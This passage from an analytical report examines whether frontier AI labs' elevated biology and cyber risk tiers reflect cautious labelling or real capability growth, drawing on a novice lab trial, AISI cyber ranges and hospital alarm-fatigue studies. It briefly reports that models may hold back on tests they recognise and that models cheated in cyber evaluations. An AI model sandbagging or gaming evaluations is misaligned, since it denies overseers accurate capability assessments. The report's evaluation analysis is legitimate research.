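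In July the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, without changing the 10²⁵ presumption. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, lists the panel's first areas of work, which include evaluations and loss of control but not a review of the threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported no change, while the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission is not clearly in breach of Article 51, because it must amend the threshold only "when necessary" and it decides when that is.

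## Biology and cyber tests as evidence of inflation or real growth

The growth of training runs shows roughly how fast models will enter the EU's category. More models also entered the elevated tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026, but the cause is harder to establish. The companies may have lowered their thresholds, so that a model now gets a higher label than an equally capable one would have got earlier. Their tests may have saturated, so that they could no longer show a model was below a threshold and designated it as a precaution. Or the models may have improved enough to cross unchanged thresholds. The first two would be designation inflation if labels rose faster than capabilities, while the third would be real growth.

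### How crowded the tiers are

The crowding differs by domain. The table covers 13 models assessed in 2026: five from OpenAI, six from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. For biology, it includes only OpenAI's newest two. "Elevated" means High or Critical at OpenAI, a Critical Capability Level at Google DeepMind, and either CB-1 or the AI research threshold at Anthropic.

| Domain | Models counted | Elevated | Near a critical level, or nearness not ruled out | Below |
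|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| AI research | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

All five models elevated for cybersecurity are OpenAI's. Anthropic's six models are missing from that row because its policy has no cyber threshold. In AI research, only GPT-6.2 Astra is elevated. thezvi quotes OpenAI calling it the first model it has deployed externally at High for self-improvement, which places OpenAI's earlier 2026 models below that level. So the companies have not raised their labels in every category, as they might have if greater caution in general explained the crowding.

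Counting only leading models raises the share with elevated labels, because the strongest models reach any threshold first. Including smaller and older models would make labels far rarer, but dangerous models would not become rarer to the same degree, because most developers assign no labels. In a comparison of eight developers' models from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, listed a biology classification only for those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI had tested Grok-4 on knowledge useful for biological weapons but gave it no classification.

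Some unlabelled models are also close behind the labelled ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An open model without a label may therefore match a closed model that was labelled at release.

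### Telling the explanations apart

Changes in wording are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the old and new definitions and ask whether a newly designated model would also meet the old one. If it would, loosening the definition did not cause the designation, even if the company did loosen it.

If companies raise designations as a precaution because older tests are saturated, scores on those tests should bunch near the top, and the stated reason should be that the company could not rule the capability out. A harder test, or a trial with people, should then show little of the ability that the designation is supposed to mark. If capabilities have really grown, newer models should succeed where older ones fail under the same conditions, on tests that are not yet saturated. Results from outside testers are stronger evidence, since a developer may have reasons to want a model above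 or below a threshold.

Saturation alone could reflect either inflation or real growth, so the useful evidence comes from testing the same models on something harder. Testers have built harder tests for cybersecurity, but in biology such tests require putting people in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive.

### Biology tests that leading models pass

Developers test models' biology capabilities mostly by asking questions. The model explains what went wrong in an experiment, picks the next step in a written procedure, or answers questions about viruses. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and questions about laboratory work taken or adapted from a set called LAB-Bench. Different companies' models saturate these shared tests at roughly the same time, so three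 companies reaching an elevated tier within a year is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Human experts used to be a natural benchmark for these tests, because a model that knew less than a trained virologist was unlikely to replace one as a novice's adviser. But by December 2025 leading systems were outperforming doctoral-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release. There is no obvious place to set the next pass mark above expert level, because nobody knows how much more a model would have to know to make up for a novice's lack of practice.

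A high score on the quiz can't rule out that a model is able to guide a novice, and it becomes weaker evidence of that ability as more incapable models pass. Suppose that 20% of models have the ability and that all of these pass. If 10% of the incapable models also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 71%. If 90% of them pass, it raises the probability only to 22%. A fail would still rule the ability out, but leading models now seldom fail, which is how Anthropic came to be in its "zone of ambiguity".

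The thresholds are also vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out six companies' definitions, which all roughly depend on whether the model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to people with little scientific training who want to make a biological weapon. The companies also measure that help against different baselines. As of May 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used those available in 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was public at the time. A model no more helpful than existing chatbots might therefore give significant help by OpenAI's standard but not by Amazon's.

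### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They spent 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory over eight weeks of summer 2025. A random half could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

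Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no protocols, and assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have given both groups the same number of successes.

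The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results mostly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. Across the whole trial, the AI group finished that task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of them.

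They then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is consistent with a modest reduction, no effect or more than a doubling. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, which is a reason to trust it less.

People's expectations were a poor guide. Before the trial, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The prediction for the AI group was about five times too high. During the trial, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The experts' overestimate is a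 problem for developers, because a company whose tests have saturated has to rely more on expert judgement.

Participants in the trial could use the Claude Opus 4 series from the start, and Anthropic had put Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution a month earlier. From 7 August they could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI was treating as High in biology. The trial is the nearest thing to a check on these recent designations, but it doesn't settle whether they were false alarms. That depends on what "significant help" means, which no company has specified. If it means doubling a novice's chances, an estimate of 1.4 suggests that the companies designated the models early, though the interval doesn't exclude a doubling. If a 40% improvement is enough, the designations were probably right.

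The trial also measured a slightly different ability from the one the thresholds describe. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so the success rates probably overstate what novices could do on their own. But a terrorist group could be more persistent than paid students and would need to succeed only once.

Other studies provide little firmer evidence. According to Hong and colleagues, most earlier public studies with human participants tested written planning or information finding, and the few that involved hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. The UK government's release says that models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. That sounds more worrying than the trial's results, but the release gives no success rates for the claim.

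### Biology after the trial

The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

The companies' later evidence still comes mainly from tests without novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate biology tests for the High and Critical tiers. According to thezvi, scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, also found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear improvement, though it describes the model as highly capable.

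Flat scores on the High tests could mean that the tests have saturated, that the ability has stopped growing, or that the model was holding back. thezvi raises the last possibility because the models are aware of being tested. Anthropic's graders also estimate how much working time its models save. This measure has no fixed maximum, and it rose by almost 80% in the latest comparison. But it depends on the graders' guesses, and the forecasts made before the laboratory trial show how wrong expert guesses about AI's help can be.

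Looser threshold wording explains little of the crowding in biology. OpenAI's 2025 revision raised its High threshold, and Anthropic's CB-1 covers much the same ground as the threshold that required ASL-3 safeguards. The strongest argument for inflation is that the first designations followed saturated tests, and the trial in which novices used models of the same generation detected no effect on its main measure. The strongest argument for real growth is that the trial was too small to detect an effect that would matter, nearly all its partial results favour AI, and the models have had more than a year to improve.

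The best explanation for why companies began placing models in elevated biology tiers in 2025 is that the tests were saturated and the companies chose to be cautious. This was probably inflation, but mild, since the companies said openly that they were unsure whether the models belonged there. The later designations, in which OpenAI says its models do reach High, are harder to judge because no one has published a test of whether the new models help a novice in a laboratory more than the old ones did.

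### Cyber tests with room at the top

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a model can attempt the whole task on a computer, without a novice or a laboratory. AISI has tested models this way since 2023 with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. It grades the challenges by difficulty, from beginner to expert.

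The easier grades no longer separate the leading models. The success rate on apprentice-level challenges rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's release. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was completing more than 85% of them, and UC Today reported that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 performed similarly. Scores were lower on the expert grade. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model had completed an expert challenge before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

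AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year.

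Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI could not say exactly by how much. AISI's longest test task takes an expert 12 hours, and both models succeeded almost every time on the six tasks that take eight hours or more, so saturation hid growth here instead of exaggerating it.

AISI keeps these tasks usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. The limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do, since an attacker could use more tokens. The results may also overstate ability, because AISI found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and some successes may not reflect the skill that a challenge was supposed to test.

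To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The table gives the results for this range and two others.

| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) |
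| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones separated models well because it gave partial credit. On a pass-or-fail test, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps. Because the test has 32 steps, AISI could see that Opus 4.6 got halfway and Mythos Preview got about two-thirds of the way. The number of completed attempts is a cruder measure. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead on that measure about 18% of the time by chance.

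Models still scored differently on the cyber range in the summer. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Far below them, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company. No one defends it, models aren't penalised for setting off alerts, and they start every attempt with access to the network. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

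### A network with no planted way in

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI gave the models an objective but no hints.

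AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had completed it in every run except one GPT-6 Astra run, which ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. AISI had underestimated AI in cybersecurity, whereas the forecasters in the biology trial had greatly overestimated it.

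Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the result as evidence about real networks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to intrusions, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though still no login details.

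That error weakens the claim about real networks more than the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

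The results line up closely with OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and both Astra models Critical, and a test that AISI built separately from OpenAI's framework also separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says the Astra models formed hypotheses and built their own tools during the runs, and that this supports their Critical designation.

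Other outside tests, by the security company Irregular, also show a jump between the two tiers. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the tests use real software and hardware with no planted flaws:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are not a reliable scale for these models. But Astra outscored Sol at every level where either model solved anything, and later models could still score higher at the elite level. There is much less room for improvement on Irregular's simplest set, where Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once.

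### Whether the Critical designations are inflated

Astra's Critical designation in cybersecurity probably didn't depend on OpenAI's looser definition, which is where the argument for inflation starts. The 2023 wording offered two routes to Critical. Astra almost certainly couldn't meet the first, which required finding and exploiting flaws in all software. The second, a novel attack on a hardened target, is in both versions, and Zero Energy is close to a direct test of it. Whether Zero Energy's network counts as hardened is debatable, since it had no human defenders and the models had a head start.

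Sceptics argue instead that companies exaggerate their models' cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its announcement implied. This weakens the case for Anthropic's lead, but it gives no reason to doubt that frontier models as a whole had improved. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took the similarity of the two models as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

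The unsolved challenges are a better reason for caution. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 models also failed the 15 hardest challenges and that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target. Someone who thinks Critical should mean that well-defended systems are no longer safe could fairly call the designation early, but they would be disagreeing with OpenAI's threshold, which is lower.

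Real growth is by far the best explanation for the Critical tier in cybersecurity. Models that OpenAI placed in different tiers got very different results on tests that other organisations ran, and the builders of the most important test had expected it to last.

It is less clear whether the High rating in cybersecurity reflects real growth, because precaution and OpenAI's looser second description of the level may both have contributed to the rating. But these factors mattered only briefly, because by September a model had gone past High in cybersecurity.

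The Critical label already has a ceiling effect. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have it, but in one of OpenAI's internal tests, which used recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%, according to Infobae. On Zero Energy, their success rates are the same and they differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI now plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. The first version took as long to build as the time between the first completion of The Last Ones in April and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

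## Hospital monitor alarms

OpenAI has placed only three models in its Critical tier, all since September 2026. That is too few to show whether people respond less to each new designation, but hospitals have much more data on the same problem. An intensive care monitor can sound an alarm every few minutes for each patient. Researchers have counted these alarms, checked how many were correct and filmed nurses to measure how long they took to respond.

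### How a monitor raises an alarm

Electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG). Other sensors measure breathing, blood pressure and the oxygen level in the blood. The monitor raises a parameter alarm when one of these measurements stays outside a set limit for a few seconds. It raises an arrhythmia alarm when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and a technical alarm when it can't get a usable signal.

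Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied 77 intensive care beds at a university hospital in San Francisco. The monitors had four levels of alarm for the patient's condition. A crisis alarm sounded three beeps continually, a warning sounded two beeps, an advisory sounded one beep, and a message appeared only as text on the screen. Alarms for the deadliest heart rhythms continued until a clinician silenced them.

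Hospitals can change the level of many alarms. The manufacturer had classified a run of three to five rapid beats from the heart's lower chambers as a crisis, but the San Francisco hospital had lowered it to an advisory. The hospital had also raised accelerated ventricular rhythm, a slower rhythm from the same chambers, from a silent message to a warning. An alarm's level therefore depends on the hospital as well as the patient's condition.

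Default limits cause many of the alarms because they don't fit every patient. The hospital's upper limit for heart rate was 130 beats a minute. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that often speeds up the heart, had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135. Nobody adjusted the settings, so the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and another 15,296 for the fibrillation itself. That came to 211 an hour for six days.

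According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers purposely choose settings with low specificity and so accept many false alarms. In signal detection terms, they set a low threshold, as in a precautionary designation, because a missed cardiac arrest is far worse than an unnecessary beep.

Poor electrode contact can also cause false alarms. When the gel dries out or an electrode lifts off the skin, the signal breaks up and the software can misclassify the noise as a dangerous rhythm. Movement can have the same effect, so a patient brushing their teeth can trigger an alarm for a life-threatening arrhythmia. But Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only about 9% of the false arrhythmia alarms they checked. The software was often a bigger problem because it did not use all seven available ECG leads (views of the heart from different angles). In 91% of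 the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead.

### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

An alarm can be accurate and still unnecessary if the patient's condition doesn't require staff to act. Better sensors and software can reduce false alarms, but not unnecessary but accurate ones.

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in March 2013. Most were silent messages. The 381,560 audible ones came to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types against the seven ECG leads and, when needed, blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. They judged 88.8% to be false. When two of them independently rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

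Grouping their counts by level gives the false alarm ratio for two of the hospital's tiers.

| Level | Arrhythmias checked | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Stopped heart, ventricular fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia | 4,811 | 82% |
| Warning | Three-second pause, accelerated ventricular rhythm, slow ventricular rhythm | 7,860 | 93% |

The top tier was more reliable, but four out of five of its alarms were still false. A single patient, whose heartbeat was hard to see in some leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. This affects the comparison between tiers but not the overall finding, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

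Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that can be fatal, but guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds or causes symptoms. There were 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time, and only 12 lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, so delaying the alarm by 30 seconds would be too slow. Drew and colleagues suggest a 10-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

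The most common alarm, with 854,901 in the month, was for premature beats from the heart's lower chambers. Doctors used to treat these with drugs, so manufacturers built alarms to detect them. In 1989 a large trial showed that patients given the drugs died more often than those given a placebo. Doctors stopped the treatment, but the alarms remained. The San Francisco hospital had made them silent.

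In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues counted an alarm as valid if it was right about the patient's condition, and as actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In a children's intensive care unit, 95.4% of heart-rate alarms were valid but 1.0% were actionable. Alarms can therefore be almost always correct and still give a nurse little reason to hurry. The same might happen with risk designations once most frontier models are dangerous.

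### The estimate of 80% to 99%

The most quoted figure on alarm fatigue is that 80% to 99% of monitor alarms need no response. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) reports this range for the share of ECG alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant", citing four studies from 1994 to 2010. One was of children in intensive care, two were of intensive care monitoring more generally, and one was a pilot study of emergency patients with chest pain and a low risk of heart trouble. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives a range of 85% to 99% and cites a 2011 publication by a medical-device association.

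The range covers different patients and different definitions, so it isn't a margin of error around one true figure. Combining false alarms with unimportant ones also hides how much could be gained from better equipment.

A review in the *American Journal of Critical Care* found 12 studies of alarm accuracy or relevance in intensive care, published between 1986 and 2015. Most of them found that only 5% to 13% of alarms were clinically relevant, according to *AJCC Article* (2018), a summary by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. However, the studies defined relevance inconsistently. Halley Ruppel, one of the reviewers, pointed out that intensive care nurses may use alarms to follow changes in a patient's condition. Such alarms can be informative even if they call for no immediate action, and by that standard the usual figures overstate the share of alarms that are useless.

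### Deaths involving alarms

The Joint Commission had reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths and 13 cases of permanent loss of function. A Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Both figures are probably far too low. Most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, and the commission warns against using its data to infer how often such events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

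These counts also include harm from causes other than alarm fatigue. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, which fatigue could explain. But in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, so some patients were harmed because there were too few alarms. The Joint Commission calls fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it.

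One case in the alert shows how a tiered system can fail. In 2010 a 60-year-old man with a head injury was in intensive care when his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, both of which set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died several days later.

### Whether repeated alarms slow nurses down

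In 2015 Bonafide and colleagues wrote that there was little empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, although laboratory experiments had shown that people learn to ignore unreliable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each room. They measured how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room.

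For each alarm, researchers counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours, then grouped the counts into 0 to 29, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Nurses responded more slowly in each successive group, both in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. Responses were slow overall, with a median of 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

The statistical test compared each nurse's response times with one another, so the result can't be due simply to some nurses being slower than others. But the study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A very sick child sets off more alarms and also keeps the nurse busier. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said it made them respond faster.

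Even if the earlier alarms did cause the delay, fatigue may not be the reason. On the ward, only 1% of the alarms for patients' conditions were actionable. A nurse who has had 80 unnecessary alarms from one child in two hours has good evidence that the next will be unnecessary too, and may reasonably finish treating another patient first. Fatigue and sensible judgement would both make a nurse arrive late, and the video can't show which was the cause.

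Bonafide's group repeated the work with 38 nurses and 100 children, this time adjusting for several factors at once. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports a median response time of 10.4 minutes, but an average of about a minute for the 50 alarms, out of 11,745, that the researchers judged critical. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when they had less than a year's experience, or when the same patient had already needed help.

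The quick responses to critical alarms suggest that much of the delay was sensible prioritising, though 50 cases are too few to show how often nurses miss a critical alarm. The slowing over a shift is better evidence of fatigue, because a nurse's judgement about which alarms matter shouldn't get worse after a few more hours with the same patients. The effect of experience could be due to fatigue that builds up over years or to better judgement.

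A German survey of 70 nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, looked for signs of accumulated fatigue. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The level of an alarm also affects how much responses slow down when a department is busy. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months, about 85% of them technical. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe patient alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour would add one second to the median for severe alarms and about 27 seconds for less severe ones.

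This suggests that a top level can keep people's attention even when lower ones lose it. But severe alarms sound until someone confirms them at the bedside, whereas less severe ones stop if the patient's readings return to normal. Staff may respond faster to severe alarms as much because of the noise as because they trust the label. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were true, and staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

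### Boston Medical Center's middle tier

Boston Medical Center tried to fix the problem by changing its alarm tiers. The hospital tested the change on a general cardiology ward whose patients wore heart monitors. Deborah Whalen, a nurse manager in cardiology at the hospital, and colleagues published the results in 2014.

*Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports that the ward had set alarms for fast and slow heart rates at the warning level, where they stopped by themselves once the heart rate returned to within the limits. Nurses often waited for this to happen instead of dealing with the cause, such as a loose electrode or a limit that didn't suit the patient, so the same alarm soon sounded again.

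The hospital decided that every audible alarm should require immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent messages and raised others, including the heart-rate alarms, to crisis level. A nurse who heard a crisis alarm now had to treat the patient or, with a second nurse's agreement, adjust the alarm limits. Staff also changed the electrodes every 24 hours. During the six-week trial, audible alarms fell by 89%.

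| | Before | During or after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate alarms | Warning, stops by itself | Crisis, requires action |
| Low heart-rate limit | 50 beats a minute | 45 |
| High heart-rate limit | 120 beats a minute | 130 |
| Audible alarms a week | 87,870 | Just under 10,000 |
| Noise | 90 decibels | 72 decibels |
| Nursing staff who found the noise acceptable | None | 64% |

The baseline count and the figures for noise and staff opinion come from America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). With 28 monitored patients, the weekly totals work out to about 450 alarms per patient per day before the change and about 50 during the trial.

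Moving alarms up to the top tier may have made the ward quieter because each crisis alarm required a nurse to deal with the cause, which prevented repeat alarms. The other changes also helped, and turning a warning into a silent message automatically reduces the number of audible alarms. The hospital made all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

ECRI reports no negative impact on patient safety, and America's Essential Hospitals says that no incident reports involved cardiac alarms after the settings changed. This is weak evidence, because serious events are rare and reports depend on staff noticing a problem and writing it down. A ward with 28 monitored patients could easily go six weeks without a serious event even if the new settings were slightly more dangerous. Neither organisation says whether nurses responded faster, which would have been the most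 direct test of whether fatigue had fallen. The hospital nevertheless extended the approach to its other monitored wards.

Drew and colleagues objected to the Boston scheme raising accelerated ventricular rhythm to crisis level so that nurses would be sure to see it. Patients tolerate this rhythm well, and guidelines recommend no treatment. In San Francisco, 95% of the alarms for it were false. The San Francisco hospital changed the alarm to a silent message and expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, though that was only about 1% of its total. Drew and colleagues still have the better argument, because a crisis alarm for something that needs no treatment breaks Boston's own rule that every sound should call for action.

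Like OpenAI's old Medium level, the Boston hospital's warning level didn't require anyone to do anything. The hospital decided alarm by alarm which conditions needed a response, rather than deleting the whole level as OpenAI did.

### Other repairs, and the evidence in 2025 and 2026

Changes to default limits alone seem to achieve less. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in which new defaults and a training session cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but nurses' attitudes to alarms and their reported fatigue did not improve. The cut may have been too small for nurses to notice, or fatigue may take longer to fade than the project lasted.

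Adjusting limits for each patient looks more promising. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. In one, nurses adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15%, and non-actionable alarms fell by 43% without compromising patient safety. But like the Boston trial, most of the nine were quality-improvement projects or studies without random assignment, so other changes on the same wards could explain some of the gains.

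Newer work often has the same weakness. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026), another quasi-experimental study, compared 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder with 53 who did not. It measured how the nurses managed alarms and how fatigued they felt, but a nurse can feel less tired of alarms without responding to them sooner.

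Delaying alarms briefly could prevent many more of them. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Jacques and Williams cite a study in which a lower oxygen limit and a 15-second delay cut alarms by more than 80%. In 2014, however, Drew and colleagues noted that studies of delays had not measured patient outcomes, so a large reduction in alarms is not evidence that delays are safe.

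In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found that "alarm fatigue" still had no agreed definition. Some studies use the term for slow responses, and others use it for how nurses say they feel. A fix can improve one without improving the other.

### Why hospitals can measure it

Despite these disagreements, hospitals are an unusually good place to study responses to warnings. A single ward can produce thousands of alarms a day, so researchers can compare busy hours with quiet ones. They can also quickly check whether an alarm was true, which they cannot do for a model's designation. For example, if the monitor signals a stopped heart while the blood pressure trace shows a normal pulse, the alarm is false. Drew and colleagues could determine whether an alarm was true or false in all but 15 of their 12,671 cases.

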